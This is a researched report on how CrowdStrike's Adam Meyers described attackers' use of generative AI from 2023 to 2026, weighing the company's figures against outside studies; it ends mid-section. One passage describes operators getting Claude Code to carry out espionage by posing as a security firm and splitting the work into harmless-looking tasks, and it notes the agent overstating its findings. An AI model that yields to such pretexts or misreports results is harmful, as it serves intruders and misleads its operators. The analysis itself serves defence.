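# Adam Meyers on how much generative AI changes cyberattacks

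## Meyers's evidence and his account of attackers in 2023

Adam Meyers heads Counter Adversary Operations at CrowdStrike, an American company that sells software and services for detecting and stopping computer break-ins. His teams track the state agencies and criminal gangs behind those break-ins. Since 2023 he has also spoken about how these groups use generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. Much of the discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), the generative models that work with text and code and are used in ChatGPT and similar products. In 2024 Meyers described generative AI as an aid to disinformation, research and script-writing. By September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), he was describing the use of AI agents in ransomware and espionage operations. An AI agent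 is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

Meyers studied political science and computer science at George Washington University, then became a penetration tester, paid by organisations to break into their systems and report the flaws. In Cyber Magazine's *The Cyber Interview* (2025), he says this work led him to develop exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of software flaws), and that curiosity then drew him to reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a hearing at which he testified, Meyers was a director of cybersecurity intelligence at the contractor SRA International and led a team of reverse engineers and incident responders for the State Department. He joined CrowdStrike in 2011 as one of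 its first employees, to build its intelligence programme. According to the company's biography, *Adam Meyers*, he now has a staff of more than 500.

Meyers testified to Congress at least three times between September 2024 and January 2025. In September he apologised to a House subcommittee for CrowdStrike's 19 July update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, grounded flights and forced hospitals to cancel operations. In November he spoke to a Senate subcommittee about Chinese hacking. *Unconstrained Actors* (Meyers 2025), his written statement to the House Homeland Security Committee, also focused mainly on China.

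### CrowdStrike's data and its gaps

Most of what Meyers knows about attacks starts with data from the sensor, a program that CrowdStrike's customers install on laptops, desktops and servers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch activity across the whole machine and resist an intruder's attempts to switch it off. It collects data according to instructions that CrowdStrike sends ten or twelve times a day (a faulty set of these instructions caused the July 2024 crash). Meyers said in his prepared statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the sensors collect trillions of events a day.

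Three groups of people work on that material. Threat hunters, in a team called OverWatch, search customers' data for intruders. Incident responders go in after a break-in and reconstruct what happened. Intelligence analysts link separate cases to the same attacker and name the group once they are reasonably confident who is responsible. The name's ending shows the group's origin, with PANDA for groups tied to China, CHOLLIMA for groups tied to North Korea, and SPIDER for criminals. In January 2025 Meyers counted 64 PANDA groups, 20 of them recently active. His analysts had also tentatively linked many other clusters of activity to China. The hunters and the analysts have worked as one unit since August 2023, when CrowdStrike (2023) announced Counter Adversary Operations.

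The combination can produce specific evidence. OverWatch responded to 304 incidents in 2024 involving one North Korean group, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, and nearly 40% of those were insider operations, in which the group had placed its own people inside companies. Because a count like that comes from cases that staff handled, it deserves more trust than a general statement about what attackers will do next.

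Meyers's figures still count only what happened to CrowdStrike's customers, who are far from a random sample of firms. In April 2024 they included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 538 of the Fortune 1000, lists of the largest American companies by revenue. That is about 60% of the top 500 and 48% of the next 500. CrowdStrike also has thousands of small and medium-sized customers, but there are many millions of such firms. At the September hearing Representative Eric Swalwell put the company's share of the market for protecting individual machines at 17.7%, which was the largest of any vendor. A gang that specialises in dentists' offices, or in firms that use a competitor's product, could do a great deal of damage without much effect on Meyers's figures.

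CrowdStrike's trend figures are harder to interpret than its counts. Meyers told the House committee that intrusions linked to China rose 150% across sectors in 2024. Chinese hackers may well have become that much more active, but the figure would also have risen if CrowdStrike had signed more of the customers they tend to target or had become better at recognising them. His statement doesn't include the number of intrusions or the number of machines monitored. Meyers acknowledges one large blind spot. Chinese groups increasingly break in through firewalls, gateways and other devices at the edge of a network, where outside security companies have little visibility and intruders leave few traces.

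An attacker's use of AI can leave even less evidence. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a persuasive email in French and sends it to an accountant in Lyon. The conversation with the chatbot took place on the criminal's computer and the AI company's servers. The accountant's machine records that someone opened a message and perhaps that a browser then loaded a false login page, but it would record the same if the criminal had written the email without AI. Similarly, a sensor can log a script's commands but not whether a person or a model wrote them. Analysts have to infer the model's role from the style of the code, files the attackers left exposed, or the AI company's disclosures. A count of attacks with confirmed AI use will therefore probably be too low, while an estimate based on how polished the phishing emails look could easily be too high.

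In his January 2025 statement, Meyers advised every organisation to protect identities, monitor its machines and combine its security data, and he recommended a type of product for each. CrowdStrike sells all three. He also suggested that Congress consider tax credits or rebates to help small businesses buy "best-in-class" security tools. An earlier version of his company biography, CrowdStrike's *Adam Meyers* as it stood in April 2024, credited him with overseeing the development of AI and other technologies for detecting attackers. This commercial interest doesn't make his advice wrong. In the January statement he also argued for police operations against criminal infrastructure at five or ten times the current rate, which would bring CrowdStrike no obvious sales, and he credited past operations with sharply reducing spam and bot activity in 2024. The commercial interest matters most for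 his broad claims about how fast the danger is growing, because those are the hardest for outsiders to check and the most useful for selling security products.

Meyers's testimony and quoted remarks can be attributed to him directly. Press releases and annual reports give the company's position, and a reporter's paraphrase can be more definite than anything he said.

### The stages of an intrusion

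Intruders usually begin an attack on an organisation with reconnaissance, then gain access, move through its systems, and steal from it or extort it, though they skip some stages and repeat others.

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before or during an attack. An intruder might collect employees' names and job titles, the IT helpdesk's phone number, and a list of the company's machines that are reachable from the internet. Most of this is reading and note-taking, often in a foreign language, which an LLM can plausibly speed up.

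Many attackers get in through social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. Phishing does this by email or text message, and vishing does it by voice call. A vishing attacker might call the helpdesk pretending to be a flustered employee who has lost a phone. Other attackers use an exploit to break in through a flaw, which is called a zero-day if they use it before a fix is available. For exploits that have become public, CrowdStrike measures the exploitation window, the time between publication and the first use by attackers. Some intruders buy a working password from another criminal.

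DFRLab (2024), the digital research lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, tried to identify which stages of a cyberattack generative AI was helping. Part of its evidence came from a June 2023 experiment in which people with varying hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. The lab concluded that social engineering stood to gain most, because convincing emails and fake audio or video are useful to novices and experts alike. It found less evidence that the models gave skilled hackers any meaningful new ability elsewhere. For example, LLMs did not appear to outperform hackers' existing tools at finding software flaws. These findings concern the models of 2023, so this report uses them only as a starting point for that year.

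The first machine an intruder controls seldom holds what the intruder wants, so the intruder tries to collect more passwords, gain an administrator's powers, and reach the servers with the valuable data. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Defenders watch it closely because an intruder on one laptop is far easier to remove than one on forty servers. When a person works live inside the victim's systems at this stage, CrowdStrike calls it an interactive intrusion, or hands-on-keyboard activity. As late as March 2025, Meyers stressed to Cyber Magazine that such break-ins "aren't fully automated" and that human operators were steering them in order to pass as legitimate users. The operator types a command, reads the result, and decides what to try next. An LLM can write some of the commands, and an AI agent could in principle take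 over the whole process.

The last stage of an attack depends on the attacker. Spies copy documents and try to stay unnoticed. Ransomware gangs encrypt the victim's files and demand payment, and Meyers reported that in 2024 they relied more and more on dedicated websites where they publish stolen data to pressure victims. A model might help a gang find embarrassing files among thousands of stolen ones, or write the demand in the victim's language.

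### Attackers at the end of 2023

In an interview at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference, in September 2023, Meyers briefly described how break-ins had changed. SiliconANGLE reported the interview in *CrowdStrike’s evolution in counter-adversary operations* (2023). CrowdStrike sponsored the segment, though SiliconANGLE says sponsors have no editorial control.

A year earlier, he said, attackers had typically used "a lot of Word documents with embedded macros and Cobalt Strike". A macro is a small program inside a document. When the victim opened the attachment, the macro ran and downloaded more software, often Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers that criminals copy and use to control computers remotely. This standard method gave security software several chances to detect the attack, because each step put something foreign on the computer.

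According to Meyers, by the autumn of 2023 attackers had largely stopped using tools that would look out of place on a company's network. They tricked someone out of a password or bought one, got past multi-factor authentication (the extra code or prompt after the password) if the company used it, and logged in. Once inside, they used tools already on the network, which security staff call living off the land, or installed a remote monitoring and management tool, the ordinary software IT departments use to repair laptops remotely. Meyers later told Cyber Magazine that this is awkward for defenders because the person using the tool may really be an authorised user doing maintenance. He also linked the change to the speed of attacks, giving an average breakout time of 79 minutes.

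CrowdStrike's published figures agree with Meyers's account. In August 2023, CrowdStrike (2023) reported a threefold rise in malicious use of remote management tools and a 583% increase in Kerberoasting. In Kerberoasting, an intruder with any ordinary account on a Windows network requests encrypted tickets for more powerful accounts and then cracks their passwords offline. According to notes for a February 2024 episode of CrowdStrike's *Adversary Universe Podcast*, which Meyers co-hosts, 75% of attacks in 2023 used no malware and interactive intrusions rose 60%. These last two figures are more informative than the first two. A 583% increase means nearly seven times as many cases, but Kerberoasting could still be rare. All of these figures come from the same sensors and hunting team as Meyers's own impressions, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

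The cause of the shift is less clear. Meyers also told Cyber Magazine that attackers went after identities because organisations had strengthened their technical defences with products that detect malicious activity on individual machines. This explanation is reasonable, although it reflects well on CrowdStrike, the leading seller of such products. Microsoft had also begun in 2022 to block macros by default in Office files from the internet, which would have pushed attackers in the same direction whatever security software their victims used.

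An attack that begins with a stolen identity depends heavily on persuading somebody by email or telephone, and DFRLab expected generative AI to help most with persuasion. So attackers had moved towards work that language models were good at, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with language models. They had also moved the decisive step away from the machine where the sensor runs. If a helpdesk worker resets a password after a convincing call, CrowdStrike's data may show a valid login but no record of the call.

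SiliconANGLE quotes no remark by Meyers on attackers' use of AI, but the article is a short write-up of a longer video, so little can be inferred from the omission. On 20 September 2023, the day the article appeared, the podcast released CrowdStrike's *Adversaries and AI* (2023), in which Meyers and his co-host, Cristian Rodriguez, did discuss how adversaries were using AI, how they might use it later, and what businesses should worry about. The published description lists these questions but not the answers. Nine days later, the two hosts discussed the company's new products, including an AI assistant for security staff called Charlotte AI, in CrowdStrike's *Inside the AI, Cloud and Platform Innovations Previewed at Fal.Con 2023* (2023).

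In May 2023 the company's president, Michael Sentonas, told SiliconANGLE that the industry had long discussed whether attackers might use AI to produce malware quickly and cheaply (*Analyzing the threat of adversarial AI in the wake of ChatGPT’s explosion*, 2023). Sentonas described this as a possibility, and the remark doesn't show what Meyers thought that year. The written record of Meyers's own judgement on attackers' use of AI appears to begin in February 2024.

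## 2024 and 2025: AI as help with deception, research and scripts

### February 2024: two intrusions and a forecast about elections

CrowdStrike published its annual review of attacks, the *2024 Global Threat Report*, on 21 February 2024, and Meyers gave interviews about it. The company's analysts had rarely seen intruders use generative AI for technical work during 2023, but they described two cases in the report.

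In February 2023 a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls INDRIK SPIDER stole credentials from a victim's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Logs recorded the intruders visiting ChatGPT while they worked in Azure's control panel. CrowdStrike concluded that the group was new to cloud systems and using ChatGPT to fill gaps in its knowledge. That is plausible, but the analysts were guessing at what the intruders had asked, and the group was also searching Google, Bing and GitHub for ways to get the credentials out.

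Later that year another gang, SCATTERED SPIDER, broke into a North American financial company and put a backdoor in the system that manages its logins. The backdoor let the gang log in as any user whose internal ID it had, so the gang ran a script to download all the IDs. The script looked like an LLM had written it. Each command had one comment (a note for human readers) followed by a new line, which matched the output of Meta's Llama 2 70B model.

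Meyers seems to have had this second case in mind when he spoke to the trade publication CRN for *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike’s 2024 Threat Report* (2024). He said attackers were occasionally experimenting with AI, but not in "malware code writing or exploit development". His example was a request for a script to extract every user ID from an Azure account. He added that his team had recovered scripts with comments like those ChatGPT writes. TIME's *How AI May Meddle With The Election Year* (2024) paraphrases his point about the comments and then quotes his warning that "this is going to get worse throughout the course of the year".

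Comments in a script are weak evidence that AI wrote it. Some programmers annotate every line, as do writers of the tutorials that attackers copy from, and an attacker hiding their use of AI can easily delete the comments. Partly for this reason, CrowdStrike said in the report that its view of attackers' AI use was "likely incomplete".

AI companies can see more because they have the requests users send to their models. A week before CrowdStrike's report came out, Microsoft and OpenAI described how state hackers were using OpenAI's models. According to TIME, a Chinese group had used them to translate technical papers, look up public information on intelligence agencies, get help with coding and research common ways of hiding processes on a computer. Hackers working with Russian military intelligence had asked the models about satellite communications and radar. Microsoft had not found any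 significant attack that used the models. These findings give Meyers's account some independent support, since they don't depend on CrowdStrike's sensors or on anyone's reading of comments.

CrowdStrike's shorter publications gave a stronger impression of attackers' use of AI than the full report did. The *2024 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (CrowdStrike, 2024) kept the claim that AI could lower the barrier for less skilled attackers, but left out how rarely the company had seen them use it. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2024) wrote that state hackers and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) were seeking to use AI to "democratize attacks". Meyers was milder in the same release, saying that threat groups "continued to experiment with new technologies, like GenAI".

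He was more worried that month about elections, and told TIME that generative AI could be a "huge factor" in them. Both outlets quote him as saying "it's really going to democratize the ability to do high-quality disinformation campaigns". In CRN, he is talking about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was not yet on sale, and his prediction depends on Sora working reliably. TIME's reporter applied the quote to state-linked hackers getting better at using AI in general, and paraphrased him as saying that AI would speed up their cyberattacks. Unless Meyers used the sentence twice, his forecast was narrower than TIME reported.

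A year later, CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* listed several influence campaigns that had used generative AI. In the largest, more than 5,000 fake accounts on X, probably run with a Chinese-language LLM, amplified divisive issues before the American presidential election. Russian-aligned operators used generative AI for text and images aimed at Israel, the United States and Europe. So Meyers was right that propagandists would adopt the tools, though the number of fake accounts doesn't show whether they changed any votes.

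### The September 2024 testimony

Representative Carlos Gimenez of Florida raised AI twice at the September 2024 hearing on CrowdStrike's outage. In the first round of questions Meyers said only that AI could be a threat or a benefit. In the second, Gimenez asked him what threat AI posed now and what threat he saw in the future.

According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, Meyers testified under oath that adversaries' use of AI had been "primarily around disinformation, misinformation, and enabling faster research". They had also used it to automate writing scripts for use during an intrusion or a ransomware operation. Gimenez asked whether AI would progress to writing malicious code. Meyers said he had done some research on this, and "I think right now it's not there". He said the user still had to know the tool chain (the programs that turn written code into working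 software), compile the code, debug it and understand where the problems were. But he added that the technology was getting better every day and needed watching.

His explanation is about the user's skill. A beginner who asked a 2024 chatbot for ransomware might get several hundred lines of code that failed to compile, and wouldn't know why. Scripts are easier for beginners. Windows runs a PowerShell script like SCATTERED SPIDER's without a separate compiling step, and a beginner can paste any error message back into the chatbot. This may partly explain why Meyers's team had found signs of AI in scripts but not in malware. His answer doesn't establish how much a model could have helped a competent malware author, who already knows how to compile and debug. He also didn't tell the committee which models he had tried or what he had asked them to do, so others can't check the research.

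He sounded more alarmed in his written statement for the same hearing. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) wrote that generative AI "has the potential to lower the barrier of entry for low-skilled adversaries" and make sophisticated attacks easier to launch. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had used almost the same sentence seven months earlier in his foreword to the 2024 report, so it is better read as the company's position than as a new judgement by Meyers. The two statements can both be true, since the written one is about potential and the spoken one is about the present, but his spoken answer is more informative because it gives a reason.

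Gimenez then asked whether the world might have to become less connected if AI generated millions of attacks a day. Meyers didn't foresee that. He said organisations would soon run their own AI systems, and attackers could poison the training data.

### Iran and the question of exploits

Meyers mentioned generative AI only once in his January 2025 statement to the House committee, in a paragraph on Iran. He wrote that Iranian groups had been among the most notable in using it for work on software vulnerabilities. He added that Iran's government aimed to use LLMs to research vulnerabilities, develop exploits and help patch the country's own networks. These uses went beyond the disinformation, research and scripts he had described in September.

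CrowdStrike worded its claim about Iranian groups' use of AI differently each time. Meyers said the groups were "leveraging" AI support. A month later, the company's analysts wrote in the 2025 report that the groups were "seeking" it. The accompanying press release (CrowdStrike, 2025) used the heading "Iran Utilizes GenAI for Vulnerability Research and Exploitation", but the sentence below it said only that Iranian groups had "increasingly explored" doing so. Neither Meyers's statement nor the report's passage on Iran describes an exploit that an Iranian group made with AI, so the evidence supports the claim that Iran wanted this ability, but not that Iran had it.

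In the same part of the report, CrowdStrike called confirmed evidence of exploits developed with LLMs "rare" and gave one example. In April 2024, somebody probably used generative AI to write an exploit for a known flaw that other people had found in GlobalProtect, a remote-access gateway from Palo Alto Networks. The exploit didn't work, but attackers still tried to reuse LLM-generated exploits.

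Meyers doesn't appear to have said in 2024 or 2025 that AI couldn't produce novel exploits. His closest remark, to CRN, was about what his team had seen attackers do by February 2024, and his September answer was about malicious code in general. It is reasonable to infer that he thought attackers couldn't use AI to create new exploits at the time.

### Deception at scale

By February 2025, CrowdStrike's account of AI centred on deception. Kurtz wrote in the foreword to the new report that malicious use was growing but "remains largely iterative and evolutionary", with only occasional cases of something entirely new. A page later he credited generative AI with a "pivotal role in sophisticated cyberattack campaigns". Meyers said in a prepared quotation in CrowdStrike's press release that Chinese espionage and "the rapid weaponization of AI-powered deception" were forcing organisations to rethink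 security. He ended by recommending a unified security platform, which CrowdStrike sells.

The cases in the report vary a lot in how much AI mattered. In February 2024, thieves used public footage of a company's chief financial officer and other employees to make deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people), and persuaded the victim to transfer $25.6 million. They probably could not have run that fraud without AI. AI mattered much less to NITRO SPIDER, a criminal group that buys search advertisements that lead to malware. Only people who click on the advertisement get the malware. Anyone who reaches the site another way, as an investigator might, sees a harmless decoy, with text and pictures that the group got from an LLM instead of making them itself.

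CrowdStrike also reported its first confirmed case of a criminal spam campaign in which an LLM probably wrote the text. The campaign dates from March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Criminals had very likely been using LLMs this way for some time without leaving enough evidence to convince the analysts.

### FAMOUS CHOLLIMA

The report's most detailed example is FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the North Korean group that gets its people hired by foreign companies, mostly as software developers. Almost all of CrowdStrike's evidence of AI use comes from the early stages of the scheme.

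An operative begins with a stolen or invented identity and a LinkedIn profile. CrowdStrike reported that the group used generative AI for the text and photographs in these profiles, and that operatives "occasionally" used AI tools to deceive recruiters during applications. Many candidates gave interview answers that did not seem to be their own, and the analysts thought LLMs were "likely" supplying them. *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* (2025), a later CrowdStrike article for customers, called this only "possible".

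Once hired, the operative asks the employer to send the work laptop to an accomplice, who keeps it running alongside others in what investigators call a laptop farm. CrowdStrike found such farms in Illinois, New York, Texas and Florida. The group installs remote management tools on the laptop so the operative can work from abroad while appearing to be in the United States. Some operatives stole code or other intellectual property, but most seemed to want the salary. CrowdStrike's profile of the group describes no use of AI in these later stages, which depend on accomplices, postal addresses and ordinary remote-access software.

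Alongside the job fraud, the group attacked software developers by inviting them to fake interviews and sending them a coding test containing malware. CrowdStrike described these operations as remarkably consistent through 2024, with small changes to how the malware was downloaded and run.

In August 2025 CrowdStrike said the group had infiltrated more than 320 companies over the previous year. Comparing that with the roughly 120 insider cases of 2024 doesn't give a growth rate, because the 2024 figure is a count of incidents, not companies.

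AI probably made the scheme easier to expand, because it lets a person with weak English produce a fluent profile in minutes and apply for many more jobs. But American agencies warned employers about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, so the fraud worked without it. Kurtz's claim in the foreword that AI "enabled" the group to create its convincing candidates is stronger than the analysts' claims, which they qualify with "occasionally" and "likely".

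### The 442% rise in vishing

In its February 2025 report, CrowdStrike said that vishing increased 442% between the first and second halves of 2024, a figure that was widely repeated. Its press release said that "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics fueled" the increase.

The full report lists the monthly counts behind the figure. OverWatch detected 2 vishing intrusions in January, 20 in May, 9 in June and 93 in December. The total rose from 49 in the first half of the year to 266 in the second, which is indeed an increase of about 442%. The counts cover only detected intrusions, so they would not normally include calls where the victim hung up. They are also small for a company with thousands of customers, and a few busy gangs could account for most of the rise.

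CrowdStrike's analysts described at least six campaigns in which callers posed as IT staff and talked employees into opening a remote support session, often with Quick Assist, a Microsoft tool for controlling another person's computer. In at least four campaigns, the attackers first sent the employee thousands of spam emails so that a call from "IT" about spam would seem welcome. In one case, the criminal group CURLY SPIDER created a hidden account on the victim's machine less than four minutes after the remote session began. The group spent nearly all of that time getting access and making sure the connection worked. The two steps that installed its software took six seconds each.

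None of this needs AI, and the report's section on vishing doesn't mention it. The analysts pointed instead to better security software, which Meyers also gave Cyber Magazine as the reason attackers moved to stolen identities. They also noted that gangs were advertising on criminal forums for English-speaking callers with remote support experience. A gang with a convincing AI voice would have less need to hire callers.

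AI may still have played some part in the rise. A caller could use an LLM to research an employee or prepare a script, and CrowdStrike's sensors would have no record of it. But the 442% figure is evidence that vishing grew among CrowdStrike's customers, or that OverWatch got better at spotting it, and the report contains no visible evidence that AI drove the growth. The same caution applies to the following year's figures. CrowdStrike (2026) counted 141% more spam emails and 563% more incidents with fake CAPTCHA lures, which imitate the tests websites use to tell people from bots.

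### The phishing experiment

CrowdStrike's 2025 report also cited an outside study in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails written by an LLM, compared with 12% for emails that were "likely human-written". The company's later article for customers described the 12% as the rate for "human-crafted phishing attempts". Both descriptions leave out the most important comparison in the experiment.

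For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists around universities, in exchange for a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but nobody told them that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would record their clicks. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

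| Group | What they received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An adapted spam email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One expert-written email for the whole group, offering a research collaboration | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| AI with human help | Separate AI emails, with a person stepping in where needed | 56% |

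The 12% is the rate for ordinary spam. Emails written by human experts did as well as the AI's. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same four rates. With groups this small, chance alone could move a click rate by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment can't show that the AI and the experts were equally good. It does make it very likely that the AI's emails worked better than the spam.

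The setting also helped the attackers. The participants were expecting targeted emails, and they had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made it easy for the AI tool to find the right person online. The researchers measured clicks, whereas a real attacker usually also needs the victim to enter a password or open a file.

AI reduced the labour involved. The tool used another model, GPT-4o, to search the web for each participant and write a profile, and the profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The experts' single email worked because everyone in the group was a student or researcher. Heiding and colleagues thought such an email was unlikely to work on a larger and more varied group, and estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. That estimate comes from an economic model, so it depends on assumptions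 about costs and returns.

A newer and much larger trial supports the point about scale. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,700 participants. Their system used each person's email address to search the web for personal information, then wrote a tailored message. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. The generic emails did equally well whether a person or an LLM had written them, so the advantage came from the personal details. Personalisation cost about $0.03 an email, or roughly $230 for everyone in the trial, which would hardly pay a human researcher to look up a dozen people.

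These experiments are the best support for the view that AI let attackers deceive more people for less money. But they are about email, and CrowdStrike's own analysts wrote that criminals were moving away from phishing and towards the telephone in 2024.

### AI-built malware in August 2025

Meyers told Congress that AI was "not there" on malicious code. Eleven months later, however, his company wrote in the summary of its August 2025 threat hunting report that lower-skilled attackers were using AI to generate scripts, solve technical problems and develop malware, tasks that had once needed advanced expertise (CrowdStrike, 2025). It named two malware families, Funklocker and SparkCat, as signs of "the emergence of GenAI-built malware".

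Meyers had warned that the technology was improving daily, so the new position doesn't make his earlier answer wrong. But "built" could mean that a model wrote the entire program for someone who couldn't code, or that it saved an experienced programmer an afternoon. Only the first would mean that the obstacle Meyers described had gone. In either case, a person still chose the victim and ran the attack. That was no longer a safe assumption after the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025.

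## 2026: intrusions run by AI agents

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that spies were using its Claude models to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

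A person began each operation by naming a target. The group's own software then split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. The agents mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be employees of a security firm running defensive tests. Each job also looked legitimate on its own.

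Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. People still decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Six months earlier, Meyers had told Cyber Magazine that human operators were steering hands-on break-ins.

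The 80 to 90% is an estimate of labour. Anthropic based it on the pace and number of requests and on patterns of activity, but didn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. Choosing the target took almost no time, but the attack couldn't have happened without it. Claude also slowed the operators down by reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

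Critics fairly objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that security companies usually share, such as the internet addresses the intruders used or the digital fingerprints of their files. Without them, outsiders can't look for the same group on their own networks or check that it was Chinese. But Anthropic did have the requests sent to its model, which are much better evidence of AI use than the script comments CrowdStrike relied on in 2024. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells Claude and ended its report by arguing that Claude's abilities made it crucial for cyber defence.

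CrowdStrike responded within days in *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), a company article that doesn't quote Meyers. The article called the 80 to 90% figure an "exponential transformation", but also pointed out that the group's techniques were conventional. The group had relied on open-source penetration testing tools and had not developed exotic zero-days. A network scanner produces recognisable traffic whether a person or an agent runs it, so much of what defenders already knew about detection was still useful.

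### The 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries"

CrowdStrike reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (February 2026) that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased 89% in 2025. The report's chapter on AI does not formally define the term. The sentence before the figure describes groups that "have integrated AI into their operations", so the 89% appears to cover all attacks by those groups, including attacks in which they did not use AI.

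CrowdStrike's numbers for PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware gang, support this reading. In a chart of AI threats, the company shows the gang's incidents rising 134%. Elsewhere in the report, it counts 198 intrusions by PUNK SPIDER in 2025, also up 134%, so the chart seems to include all of the gang's intrusions, whether or not they used AI. In some of them, the gang ran scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract credentials from backup software, and probably used scripts from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to destroy evidence. But CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the 198 intrusions involved such scripts.

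Part of the 89% increase could come from how analysts label groups as AI-enabled. A gang that attacks more often gives them more chances to find an AI-written script, so the label will tend to go to groups that had a busy year. CrowdStrike also doesn't explain whether it compared the same groups in both years. If it counted a group only from the year it started using AI, the total would rise as more groups adopted the tools, even if none of them attacked more often.

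The analysts wrote that AI mostly improved established techniques rather than creating new kinds of attack, and that attackers had evidently not adopted agents "at scale". One of their examples was LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian state group FANCY BEAR used against Ukrainian government bodies. The program used a language model to write commands for collecting documents instead of carrying a full set of them. CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness over ordinary malware.

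Meyers sounded more alarmed in the press release. "This is an AI arms race," he said in a prepared quotation, adding that AI was "compressing the time between intent and execution" (CrowdStrike, 2026). Kurtz used nearly the same phrase in his foreword to the report, so it probably reflects the company's message more than Meyers's own thinking. Meyers was milder at a press briefing, where he said of malware that AI "can enable the threat actor and we expect to see more of this" (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). Palmer also changed the meaning of the 89% figure, writing in the opening sentence that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, when CrowdStrike had counted attacks by groups that use AI.

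### Meyers on agentic adversaries

By September 2026 Meyers was talking about "agentic adversaries", CrowdStrike's term for hacking groups that use AI agents in their operations. In an interview at Fal.Con, he said CrowdStrike had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. SiliconANGLE, a paid media partner of the event, reported the interview in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026).

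If the number is about right, agents had spread quickly since February, when CrowdStrike said attackers weren't using them at scale. The number counts groups, so it doesn't measure how many attacks they carried out or how many succeeded. CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named groups, and 26 would be about 9% of them if all 26 have names. Meyers didn't say how much of an intrusion an agent must carry out for the group to be counted, and he gave no number for the earlier year. His team may also have become better at recognising agents since then.

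Meyers's criminal example was REVENANT SPIDER, which he said was using an agent in an intrusion. "AI agents are now part of ransomware operations," he added. One gang makes that statement true but doesn't show how common the practice is. Meyers isn't quoted on which stages of the attack the agent handled.

An agent working for VAULT PANDA, a group tied to China, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. That is too fast for a person who reads each result before typing the next command, but an ordinary script could go much faster, so the pace alone doesn't prove that an AI was choosing the commands. Meyers's remark that his team was "watching it learn in real time" is better evidence, because it suggests the agent was changing its commands in response to what happened. A fixed script can't do that unless its author anticipated the problem. The article doesn't include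 the command log, which would show whether the agent adapted in this way.

A high number of commands isn't necessarily a sign of skill. An agent that makes more mistakes will need more commands, and an experienced hacker might have reached the same files with 50 commands. Meyers described an intrusion that took minutes "from start to finish", but he isn't quoted on what the agent obtained or whether a person approved any of its steps, as the operators did in Anthropic's case.

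In October, CrowdStrike published more detail on four groups whose agents had made decisions and executed commands during 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). Two groups had built sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a language model to outside tools. The other two used simple harnesses and still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such campaigns on a larger scale was the cost of using the models, and that engineering difficulty mattered less.

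Meyers told Congress in September 2024 that AI was "not there" on malicious code because the user still had to compile and debug it. Agents weaken that reason, because they can run a program, read the error message and try again without asking anyone. Skill still matters, since CrowdStrike's analysts wrote in February that less capable attackers often failed to notice mistakes in AI output. By October the company expected low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. The two groups with simple harnesses give this forecast some support.

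### Changed counts and Kurtz's "almost half"

Agents also make it harder for CrowdStrike to count intrusions. Earlier editions of its annual hunting report covered only interactive intrusions. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August 2026 and covering the year to 30 June, also includes automated attacks. The change was sensible because an intrusion like VAULT PANDA's might otherwise have gone uncounted.

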